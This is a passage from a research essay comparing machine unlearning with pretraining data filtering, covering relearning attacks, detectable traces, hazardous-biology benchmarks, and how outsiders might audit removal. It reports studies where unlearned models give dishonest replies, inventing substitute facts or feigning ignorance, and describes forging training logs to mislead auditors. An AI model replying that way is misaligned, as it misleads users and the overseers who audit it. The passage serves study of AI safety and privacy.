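Filtered models that had seen little or nothing of the topic still scored about 40% on WMDP, above the 25% that researchers often treat as the ideal for unlearned models. RMU and ELM reduced Zephyr's accuracy to about 30%. Zephyr is a different model, and O'Brien and colleagues' filters may have let some relevant text through, so a Zephyr that never learned the topic might not score 40%. But a score of 30% on questions with so many clues suggests that unlearning went too far. An observer could test for this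 using only the guessable questions, since a model that never learned the topic would still beat chance on them.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models treated with the best post-hoc methods had. One of those methods was *circuit breaking*, which trains small adapters to make the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones, while keeping its activations on other text the same.

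In a second experiment, which is more informative about traces, O'Brien and colleagues trained the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, with the same settings. The model with circuit breaking quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models' scores didn't change because they had no such knowledge to recover. A model can't learn much specialised virology from general Wikipedia articles, so the model with circuit breaking must have kept that knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the same kind of recovery when they trained unlearned image classifiers on retained images.

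O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, whereas the models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. A model that never learned a subject should still be able to read about it, so an observer who sees only text could check for unlearning by looking for a topic on which a model can't answer from a passage in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues count the filtered models' ability to use the abstract as a weakness, because a user could supply hazardous information through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to several attacks but also introduced the same sign of unlearning.

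O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology to the filtered data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. If it had worked, the false beliefs would themselves have been a trace.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is crude because most documents mix text that should be removed with text that should be kept. In Rathi and Radford's training data, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier labelled medical, about half of the tokens were not medical. A document filter therefore misses many medical sentences and also removes a lot of non-medical text.

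Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, and tried two ways of using it. *Loss masking* keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Both methods leave the rest of the document intact.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the model with removal, and about 1/30 of that used to train the model with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. These figures reflect how little medicine a model has learned by the end of training, not how slowly it would relearn it.

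To test relearning, Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. At the largest size, the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps. The filtered models improved more gradually.

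The filtered models' answers are rare examples of a language model's output on a subject it was hardly trained on. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with removal described botulism as the formation of a new cell and then repeated the words "cell division" again and again. Such repetition therefore doesn't prove that a model has undergone unlearning, although unlearning often causes it. These models were small, and a larger one would probably make more sensible guesses, so a developer who wants to know whether an unlearned model's nonsense is suspicious should compare it with the output of a filtered model of the same size.

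Rathi and Radford also tested whether a developer can still control a model's behaviour on a subject it doesn't know. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and rarely refused other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

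To refuse medical questions correctly, a model has to recognise medical content even if it has learned no medicine. Rathi and Radford trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others, and it worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. But a classifier separating texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease did much worse on models trained with token filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models have learned to distinguish tokens they were trained on from tokens they weren't.

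If that is right, it could be a trace specific to token filtering. An observer with the weights could look for a large group of words that the model treats as similar only because it never learned to predict them. Deleting whole documents may not leave this trace, since the document-filtered models separated the two medical fields better.

Token filtering also makes it less clear what the reference model is. Removing whole documents gives a model trained on $D \setminus F$, but hiding half the words in a document gives a model that no subset of the original documents would produce.

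### Suppression during training

Filtering doesn't teach the model how to behave on the missing topic. Glarou and Jaggi add training that does, using the removed documents as negative examples. Their models train on a web corpus without the most medical 20% of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. The table gives results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. Losses are in nats per token, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much training on PubMed papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

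| | PubMed papers | Answers to medical questions | Answers to biology questions | Training needed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.21 | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.05 | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +8.04 | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Relearning medicine takes about 20 times as much training after DETER as after filtering alone. This is a clear success by the standard of Glarou and Jaggi, who wanted medicine to be hard to relearn. But the filtered model is much closer to a model that never learned medicine. The DETER model doesn't resemble such a model, and an observer who timed the relearning could tell the two apart.

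The observer wouldn't need to train the models. An increase of 0.21 nats means that the filtered model gives each correct token of a medical paper, on average, about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. For the DETER model, the figure is about one 3,000th. Somebody who can read token probabilities could probably identify the DETER model from a sentence or two. Gradient ascent causes the same overshoot when it is applied after training, and moving it into the training run doesn't prevent the overshoot.

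The overshoot also accounts for part of the 20-fold difference, because the DETER model starts with a higher loss than a model that never learned the content would have. The token counts are also a poor guide to how quickly a model would learn medicine, because they measure how quickly it adapts to medical writing. Glarou and Jaggi tested the models with 521 million parameters on medical questions at the point where each matched the unfiltered model on PubMed papers. The filtered model's loss on the questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than the 1.37 before the extra training. It had become better at predicting the text of medical papers but no better at answering medical questions. This is probably also why the filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were tested on questions about specific facts,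 resisted 300 million tokens of training.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to their already filtered model, so the figure of 0.15 million tokens measures what RMU adds to filtering, not how a fully trained model would fare after RMU, which is the usual case for post-hoc unlearning. Rathi and Radford's comparison is closer to that case, and there the RMU model relearned faster than every filtered one. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, RMU moved a model that was close to the reference away from it. The model's loss on medical papers rose from 0.21 above the unfiltered model's to 4.05 above it.

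In their smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppression with more natural targets. One version trained the model to match the predictions its own checkpoint had made on medical text 5% of the way through training. Another used the predictions of a small model trained only on filtered data, which is similar to matching a reference model. Gradient ascent resisted relearning better than either. The ranking might well be reversed for a developer who wants the model to look as if it never learned the content, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't measure how far each version was from the filtered model.

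The biology column shows how much filtering harmed a neighbouring subject that the developer meant to keep. Filtering out medicine raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since medical texts contain biology and a perfect reference model wouldn't have been trained on them either. The rest comes from removing documents that weren't medical.

### Filtering mistakes

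Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to remove nearly everything medical. On a labelled test set, it caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. At those rates, for every 1,000 medical documents in the data, the filter removes 990 and misses 10, and it also removes about 1,210 non-medical documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also preferred to remove too much. Their strong filter took out 8.4% of the documents in the main training run. Using the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.9%, which suggests that most of the 8.4% was harmless. A model trained on what remains will be weaker in nearby subjects than a model whose data never included the topic. That extra weakness can be measured, so a cautious filter leaves a larger trace of this kind.

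A lenient filter leaves more of the topic in the data. If Glarou and Jaggi had chosen the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of mistakes by flipping some of their token labels at random. When the labels were good, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more could compensate, though the model would do somewhat worse on everything else.

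Models can also learn a surprising amount from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short quotations in its English training documents. Part of the Marroz biography might likewise survive filtering as a sentence in a review of someone else's novel.

A list of forbidden words can't catch text that describes something without naming it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives an example involving preferences rather than knowledge. Small models learned from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, such as bears or eagles. The experimenters screened out any text that named the animal, but the small models still picked up the preference. A larger model then searched the remaining text for indirect references. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which come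 from a small part of the data, than for general tendencies such as toxicity.

People also disagree about what a filter should remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewed what several filters kept and removed. The filters kept an advertisement for cannabis gummies that one annotator read as a possible invitation to drug use. The annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences of practical advice, including health information for people with a particular condition. Two developers who both try to remove "drugs" could therefore produce noticeably different models.

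Even if a filter makes no mistakes, the model can still infer some of the removed content from the text that remains. Suppose the developer removes every page that names Delfina Marroz, but an article on Portuguese publishing still mentions "the Lisbon-born author" of her best-known novel. The model could connect the novel with Lisbon without reading her name. A model retrained without the named pages would make the same connection, so the connection isn't a trace. Stricter filtering helps, but Liu and colleagues found that it can require discarding a large share of the training data.

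### How to test for traces of filtering

These three studies of filtering measured how much a model knows and how quickly it relearns, but not whether an observer could tell a filtered model from one whose training data never included the topic. No published study appears to have tested this. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used their unlearning detectors to compare unlearned models with their originals.

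Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) address a closely related question in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They take a question about Harry Potter, rewrite it without the identifying names, and subtract the model's activations for one version from those for the other. Across many such questions, the differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, but scatter for TOFU's invented authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scatter was on average 0.69 higher for the invented authors across ten models, although this figure comes from whichever layer separated the two best. The researchers say the ideal check would be a model trained from scratch without the subject, but consider this too expensive.

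O'Brien and colleagues have released models that come close to this ideal. Their collection includes an unfiltered model, several filtered ones and versions with circuit breaking, all of the same size. A researcher could ask each model about hazardous biology and compare the scatter. If the measure detects real ignorance, the filtered models should show the same scatter as they do on invented subjects. If a model with circuit breaking also did, that would be a warning sign, since it still has the knowledge. But the collection has only one model of each kind, so nobody could separate the effects of filtering from those of the random seed.

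A proper test would need many models, which is practical if they are small. Training one of Glarou and Jaggi's 113-million-parameter models takes roughly 1/15,000 as much computation as training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. The test could use an invented topic, such as an island with its own towns, plants and politicians, so the experimenter knows exactly which documents mention it.

1. Write several thousand documents about the island in different styles, including some that mention it only in passing.
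2. Train ten models on an ordinary corpus without these documents.
3. Mix the documents into the corpus, run a realistic filter over the mixture, and train ten models on what is left, using the same number of tokens.
4. Train ten more models on the full mixture, then make each of them unlearn the island.
5. Train detectors on half of the models in each group and test them on the other half. Do this separately for observers with text, probabilities and weights, using both questions about the island and unrelated prompts.

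With a perfect filter, the models in steps 2 and 3 would come from the same distribution, and no detector could beat chance. With an imperfect filter, a detector's success on questions about the island would suggest that the filter had missed some documents, and its success on questions about real islands would suggest that the filter had removed harmless ones. Repeating step 3 with placeholders would show what the placeholders add. Researchers could then compare the detectors' accuracy on the filtered and unlearned models.

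An experiment with an invented island can't test how noticeable a missing subject is, because nobody expects a model to know about the island. To test that, experimenters would have to remove a real subject, such as medicine, from the training data and ask observers who have never seen the unfiltered version of the model to guess what is missing.

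## Whether indistinguishability is the right goal for hazardous knowledge

When people withdraw their data, they want the developer to stop using it, and a model that is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data meets that request. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge wants to prevent anyone from using the model to hurt people. Matching a reference model that never saw the hazardous content achieves this only if the reference model is itself safe, which is doubtful for several reasons.

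### What the goal offers

A developer can use a reference model to judge when to stop unlearning, but researchers who don't have one tend to choose a target by convention. *Unlearners Can Lie*, for example, treats 25% accuracy on WMDP as ideal, although O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored well above that. Yoon and colleagues add that a blanket refusal can push a text-overlap score towards zero, whereas a retrained model would still give some partly correct answers.

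Overshooting can also make a model less safe, because anyone who can read its probabilities may recognise the removed answer by how unlikely it has become. If the probabilities match the reference values, they reveal only what someone without the knowledge could guess.

Indistinguishability also keeps the removal private. That matters for Delfina Marroz, but a developer who removes a hazardous subject may well announce it, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they released their filtered models. Anyone who has read the announcement is already certain that the subject was removed. No unlearning method can hide the removed category from that reader, because in the earlier formula for an observer's belief under an (ε, δ) guarantee, a belief that starts at 1 stays at 1 whatever ε is.

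The details of what was removed may still be worth hiding. A forget set for hazardous biology lists what experts consider most dangerous, so someone who recovered it would know what to look for. Au and colleagues reconstructed most of the removed prompts on their benchmarks from model replies alone, though they knew roughly what those prompts looked like.

Searching a large collection for the removed documents is harder. In Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, the share of flagged documents that the developer really removed is

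$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of documents removed, $t$ is the chance that the detector flags a removed document and $f$ is the chance that it flags any other. Suppose $t$ is 80%, $f$ is 5% and there is one removed document for every 100 others. The precision is then about 14%, so roughly six out of seven flagged documents are false leads.

A developer who has announced the category therefore needs less than full indistinguishability. The model only has to keep an observer who knows the category from learning anything more about the forget set. A model that refused every question in the category could do this against an observer who sees only text, although it would look nothing like a reference model. It would also refuse harmless questions from students and researchers.

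### What a model can do without the material

A model can infer facts that nobody taught it. Suppose the developer removes every statement of Marroz's birth year, but a retained interview mentions that she turned thirty in 1961. A model that can subtract will still answer 1931 when asked what year she was born.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to hazardous knowledge. School chemistry is enough to derive some dangerous results, but removing all of it would be far too broad. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about computer security, where a model might rebuild an attack from basic programming concepts. It distinguishes knowledge, which is often a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. Both papers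 rely on examples and don't measure how often models combine harmless knowledge in this way.

Under the strict definition, an unlearned model should draw such conclusions, because the reference model would. A model that reasons better will draw more of them, so a more capable model trained on the same filtered data could be more dangerous than the old one, even though neither saw the removed material.

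When a removed fact resurfaces, however, the model may have remembered it rather than inferred it. Peleg and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned the Challenger disaster with RMU on their narrow training data. Direct questions revealed only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions, which describe the disaster without naming it, raised the figure to 80%. The number of seconds between liftoff and the shuttle's breakup is hard to infer, so the model had presumably remembered it. A reference model helps to separate the two cases because it never learned the content and can only infer it.

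Users can also supply the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has dangerous instructions from elsewhere and needs a model only to explain the difficult parts. Another user might need a single detail that seems harmless on its own. In both cases the danger depends partly on what the user knows, which no change to the training data can control.

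The table shows where resembling a reference model and preventing harm call for different behaviour.

| Situation | A reference model | What a developer may want for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a removed fact | Guesses or says it doesn't know | Refuses |
| The fact follows from retained text | May work it out | Doesn't reveal it |
| The user puts the material in the prompt | Uses it | Refuses to help |
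| Someone trains the model on the subject | Learns as any beginner would | Learns slowly or not at all |

Barez and colleagues define forgetting in absolute terms. The system should no longer retain or show any knowledge or behaviour that the forget set demonstrates, and the knowledge should stay inaccessible when someone deliberately tries to recover it. A reference model can fail both requirements. The last row of the table matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train. A developer worried about misuse would welcome the slow relearning that Glarou and Jaggi achieved with DETER, even though it is a trace under the strict definition.

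One reply, which Yoon and colleagues support, is that indistinguishability was never meant to provide safety. They agree that preventing a model from revealing something is valuable, and often sufficient when the aim is to control outputs. But they classify this as policy, and say that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, not whether unlearning has occurred. They can therefore keep their definition of unlearning, but only by conceding that hazardous knowledge needs another goal.

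Another reply is to make the model resemble a reference model and also add refusals or filters for whatever it can still do. This is reasonable for a model that people use through a company's service, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filter. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter has to recognise the forbidden content to block it, so the system as a whole still contains some of the knowledge.

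Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty within the model itself, since a model that no longer understands security flaws may not notice them in code that it writes or reviews. The evidence suggests that this loss is partial, because Rathi and Radford's models, trained without medical content, could still recognise medical text and learn to refuse health questions. But recognising a subject takes less knowledge than telling dangerous requests from harmless ones within it.

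### Deciding what the reference model should lack

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues argue that this standard is hard to apply because someone must first decide what to leave out of the training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but some personal photographs in it showed him, and the model can still draw a close likeness of him. Preventing this might mean also removing images of other cartoon mice, which nobody had objected to.

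The boundary is at least as unclear for hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a rule against helping people make weapons should cover only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. The training data doesn't determine where to draw this line. For instance, stricter and more lenient settings of O'Brien and colleagues' filter would produce different reference models for the same subject.

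The reference model proposed by Triantafillou and colleagues, trained without any example of the concept, gives a definite target once somebody has listed the examples. But this approach assumes that some documents express the concept. If no document contains a certain dangerous procedure but the model can assemble it from harmless ones, the list of examples is empty. The reference model is then trained on the same data as the original, so perfect unlearning changes nothing. The developer could count the harmless documents as examples, but that would again mean removing school chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues don't claim to cover such cases, since they limit their definition to concepts for which leaving out a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful comparison.

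Peleg and colleagues observe that the retain set, the material a developer trains the model to keep, determines what the model effectively forgets, so in practice it often sets the boundary. A developer could make this choice explicit by listing the topics to remove and the neighbouring ones to keep, and giving the list to a regulator. Developers would still disagree about where the boundary belongs, but each unlearned model would have a definite standard to meet.

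### Feigned ignorance and open refusal

Suppose a developer agrees on such a list and trains a chat model to answer questions about the removed subject exactly as its reference model would, with a guess in some cases and "I don't know" in others. Users may then believe wrong guesses about a subject the developer deliberately removed.

*Unlearners Can Lie* makes the fullest case against indistinguishability as a goal. It counts an unlearned model's reply as dishonest if the model confidently gives the removed information, invents a substitute, or claims to be unsure and then abandons that claim when a user rephrases the question. In one example, a model treated with RMU invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market over severe heart risks. By this standard, methods that replace facts with plausible alternatives, such as Eldan and Russinovich's, also produce dishonest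 replies, because an invented fact misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty does.

When a reference model replies that it doesn't know where Marroz was born, the reply is true, but the same reply from an unlearned model is true only if the knowledge is gone from its weights. If a developer matches the reference model's text but leaves the biography in the weights, the model's claim of ignorance is convincing but false. Matching the distribution of the weights would make the claim true, so honesty is a reason to want this stricter form of indistinguishability.

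*Unlearners Can Lie* tested nine methods, and none met all of its standards. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused many open questions but still picked the right option on many multiple-choice questions. The paper also tested whether refusals were stable by asking a follow-up question after each one. A model that refuses 80% of the questions at first and keeps refusing on half of those scores 40%.

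The experimenters also added "I don't know" as an option in multiple-choice questions, then replaced it with "I like the weather in California." Some models trained with gradient ascent chose the weather sentence about as often as they had chosen "I don't know." When the experimenters shuffled the options, both rates fell towards chance, so the models had been choosing a position in the list rather than admitting ignorance. The paper's own method, ReVa, starts with a model that has already undergone unlearning with RMU and trains it to refuse by adjusting its internal activations. Its two-round refusal score was nearly double that of the next best method.

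A high score on this test conflicts with indistinguishability, because the test's ideal model refuses every question about the forget set, while a reference model often guesses. Yoon and colleagues reply that wrong guesses are an expected result of missing evidence. Their criterion is whether the unlearned model guesses as a retrained one would, and they treat abstention as a separate policy that a company may add. This keeps the definition consistent but does not help a user who believes a wrong guess.

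When a model refuses openly, users know to look elsewhere. The refusals also reveal roughly where the boundary of the removed region lies, and how much harm that does depends on whether the boundary was secret. If the developer has announced the hazardous subject, the boundary was mostly public already. Refusing openly then seems better than pretending, because honest users aren't left with false beliefs and a would-be attacker learns little. The refusals should cover a region that the developer is willing to reveal, because a patient questioner could map the forget set if the refusals followed it closely.

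Indistinguishability is a better goal for one person's data than for hazardous knowledge. A model that refuses to discuss the novelist Delfina Marroz reveals that there was something to hide. If it has really lost her biography, it can truthfully answer that it has no information about her, as it does for any unknown novelist.

A developer could also disclose the removal in the model's documentation and let the model answer as a reference model would. That would be honest about removing the subject as a whole, but users who hadn't read the documentation could still mistake the model's guesses for facts.

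### How an outsider could check

The traces that imperfect unlearning leaves are bad for secrecy but useful to inspectors. After perfect unlearning, a regulator who examines only the released model can't tell whether the developer unlearned the material, retrained the model without it, or never had it in the training data.

A regulator may not mind if an unlearned model can be distinguished from one that never learned the content, as long as it lacks the dangerous knowledge. But a low test score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the test fails to reveal it. Without a reference model that never learned the content, nobody can say what score such a model would get. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that retraining large language models is usually infeasible and that outside auditors can't get companies' private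 training data.

Gulati and Wunder show how misleading a test can be when nobody checks it against a reference model. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning with 200 of the records left out. A membership test should have scored these retrained models near 0.5, which is chance. For one collection of records, taken from books, the score was as low as 0.122, so the test would have rejected models that had never been fine-tuned on the 200 records.

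The comparison records were probably the cause. The 200 records came from books that were probably in the base model's original training data, while the comparison records came from books that probably were not. When Gulati and Wunder switched to comparison records from the same source for one of the two models, the score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. An outside tester without the retrained model could easily have accused the developer of failing to delete the data.

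Seeing the weights, or even a full record of the training, does not establish whether a model learned the content either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a developer can forge such a record. Each training step changes the weights according to the average gradient over a small batch of examples. In a model with one weight, a batch might contain a page of the Marroz biography, with a gradient of 0.6, and a recipe, with a gradient of 0.2, for an average of 0.4. Two other recipes with gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 have the same average, so they would change the weight by the same amount.

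In a real model, the replacement batch has to match the original across all the weights, closely enough to pass for ordinary rounding differences between computers. A developer could replace every batch that contained the biography and present the result as the log of a run that never used it, without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues made such replacements for standard models and datasets, and concluded that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, not about the resulting weights.

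They also conclude that defining unlearning by closeness to a retrained model is a mistake. Their argument doesn't establish this for the definition used here, which compares how often each procedure produces each kind of model. The forged log shows that a run without the biography could have produced these weights, but not that such runs produce them as often as unlearning does. However, an auditor normally has only one model and one log, so can't observe those frequencies. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on a retrained model as generally not auditable, and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

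An inspector can learn more with privileged access. Gulati and Wunder observe that a regulator may have both the original and the unlearned model, while an ordinary user of a company's service does not. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers a provider who passes tests of a model's outputs while leaving its internal representations unchanged. Its verifier therefore gets both models and their activations, and tests whether the activations have changed more on the forget set than on similar retained data.

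A change in the model's internals doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was removed, since Ataee and Triantafillou found that larger internal shifts tended to go with more recovery of that knowledge. Keeping the original model for inspection also means storing a copy of the hazardous knowledge that somebody could steal.

Records can fill part of the gap. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a removal as successful only if the model passes its tests and inspectors confirm that the source data and its copies are gone. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) builds deletion on stored training records, but notes that recovering an exact model state and achieving a desired behaviour are separate questions. For hazardous knowledge, a regulator needs evidence on both, because a developer could document the removal of every listed file and the model could still work out the dangerous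 parts.

Some researchers set up a check on unlearning before or during the initial training. In *TrustErase* (2026), an independent authority carries out the initial training and issues secret keys. The authority can later construct an honestly unlearned version of the model and compare it with the one the provider delivered. In *SMS* (2025), data owners plant hidden marks in their data before training and later check whether the marks have disappeared from the model.

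Schemes like these could let only an inspector who holds the secret detect removal, which would resolve much of the conflict. They suit hazardous knowledge less well because it comes from documents that nobody marked in advance. A developer who found the marks could also remove only the marks.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes a data owner who asks for removal, a provider who carries it out and an auditor who checks it. Hazardous knowledge usually has no data owner with a copy of the material and a personal reason to check, so more depends on the auditor.

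### Why personal data is different

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because the developer has to remove particular records rather than a general capability. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a formal definition, *deletion-as-control*, that comes close to indistinguishability. Suppose Alice gives a company her data and later asks for its deletion. Everything the company then stores should have a similar distribution to what it would have stored if she had never contributed but everyone else had behaved as if she had. Perfect retraining satisfies this if the company keeps only the remaining dataset.

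If Alice objects that the company used her data without consent, Bogen and colleagues suggest that it may not matter whether the model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. But if the model could still infer how to build a weapon from the remaining data, that would defeat the purpose of removing the hazardous content.

Making a model resemble one retrained without the data doesn't cover everything people mean by privacy. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that never saw a person's records but can guess her health from what it learned about similar people and from details a user types in. California's privacy regulators treat such an inference as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete the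 underlying data. Lawyers still dispute how the European right to erasure applies to trained models.

Tests can also make a deletion look more complete than it is. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made a Llama 3 model unlearn, in English, some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The model passed the benchmark's test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed when the same questions were written in Hindi script. They argue that privacy requires that information can't be reached by any relevant route, and that tests can provide evidence of this but can't certify it. Their result counts against judging resemblance in only one language. Resemblance could still be the right goal, because a reference model would not have learned the facts in any language.

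Some people who ask for deletion need the model never to reveal the information, as a developer does with hazardous knowledge. Someone hiding from a stalker wants the model never to reveal her address, even if it also appears in property records that the developer is allowed to keep. A model that perfectly matched its reference could still reveal the address, because the reference could have learned it from those records.
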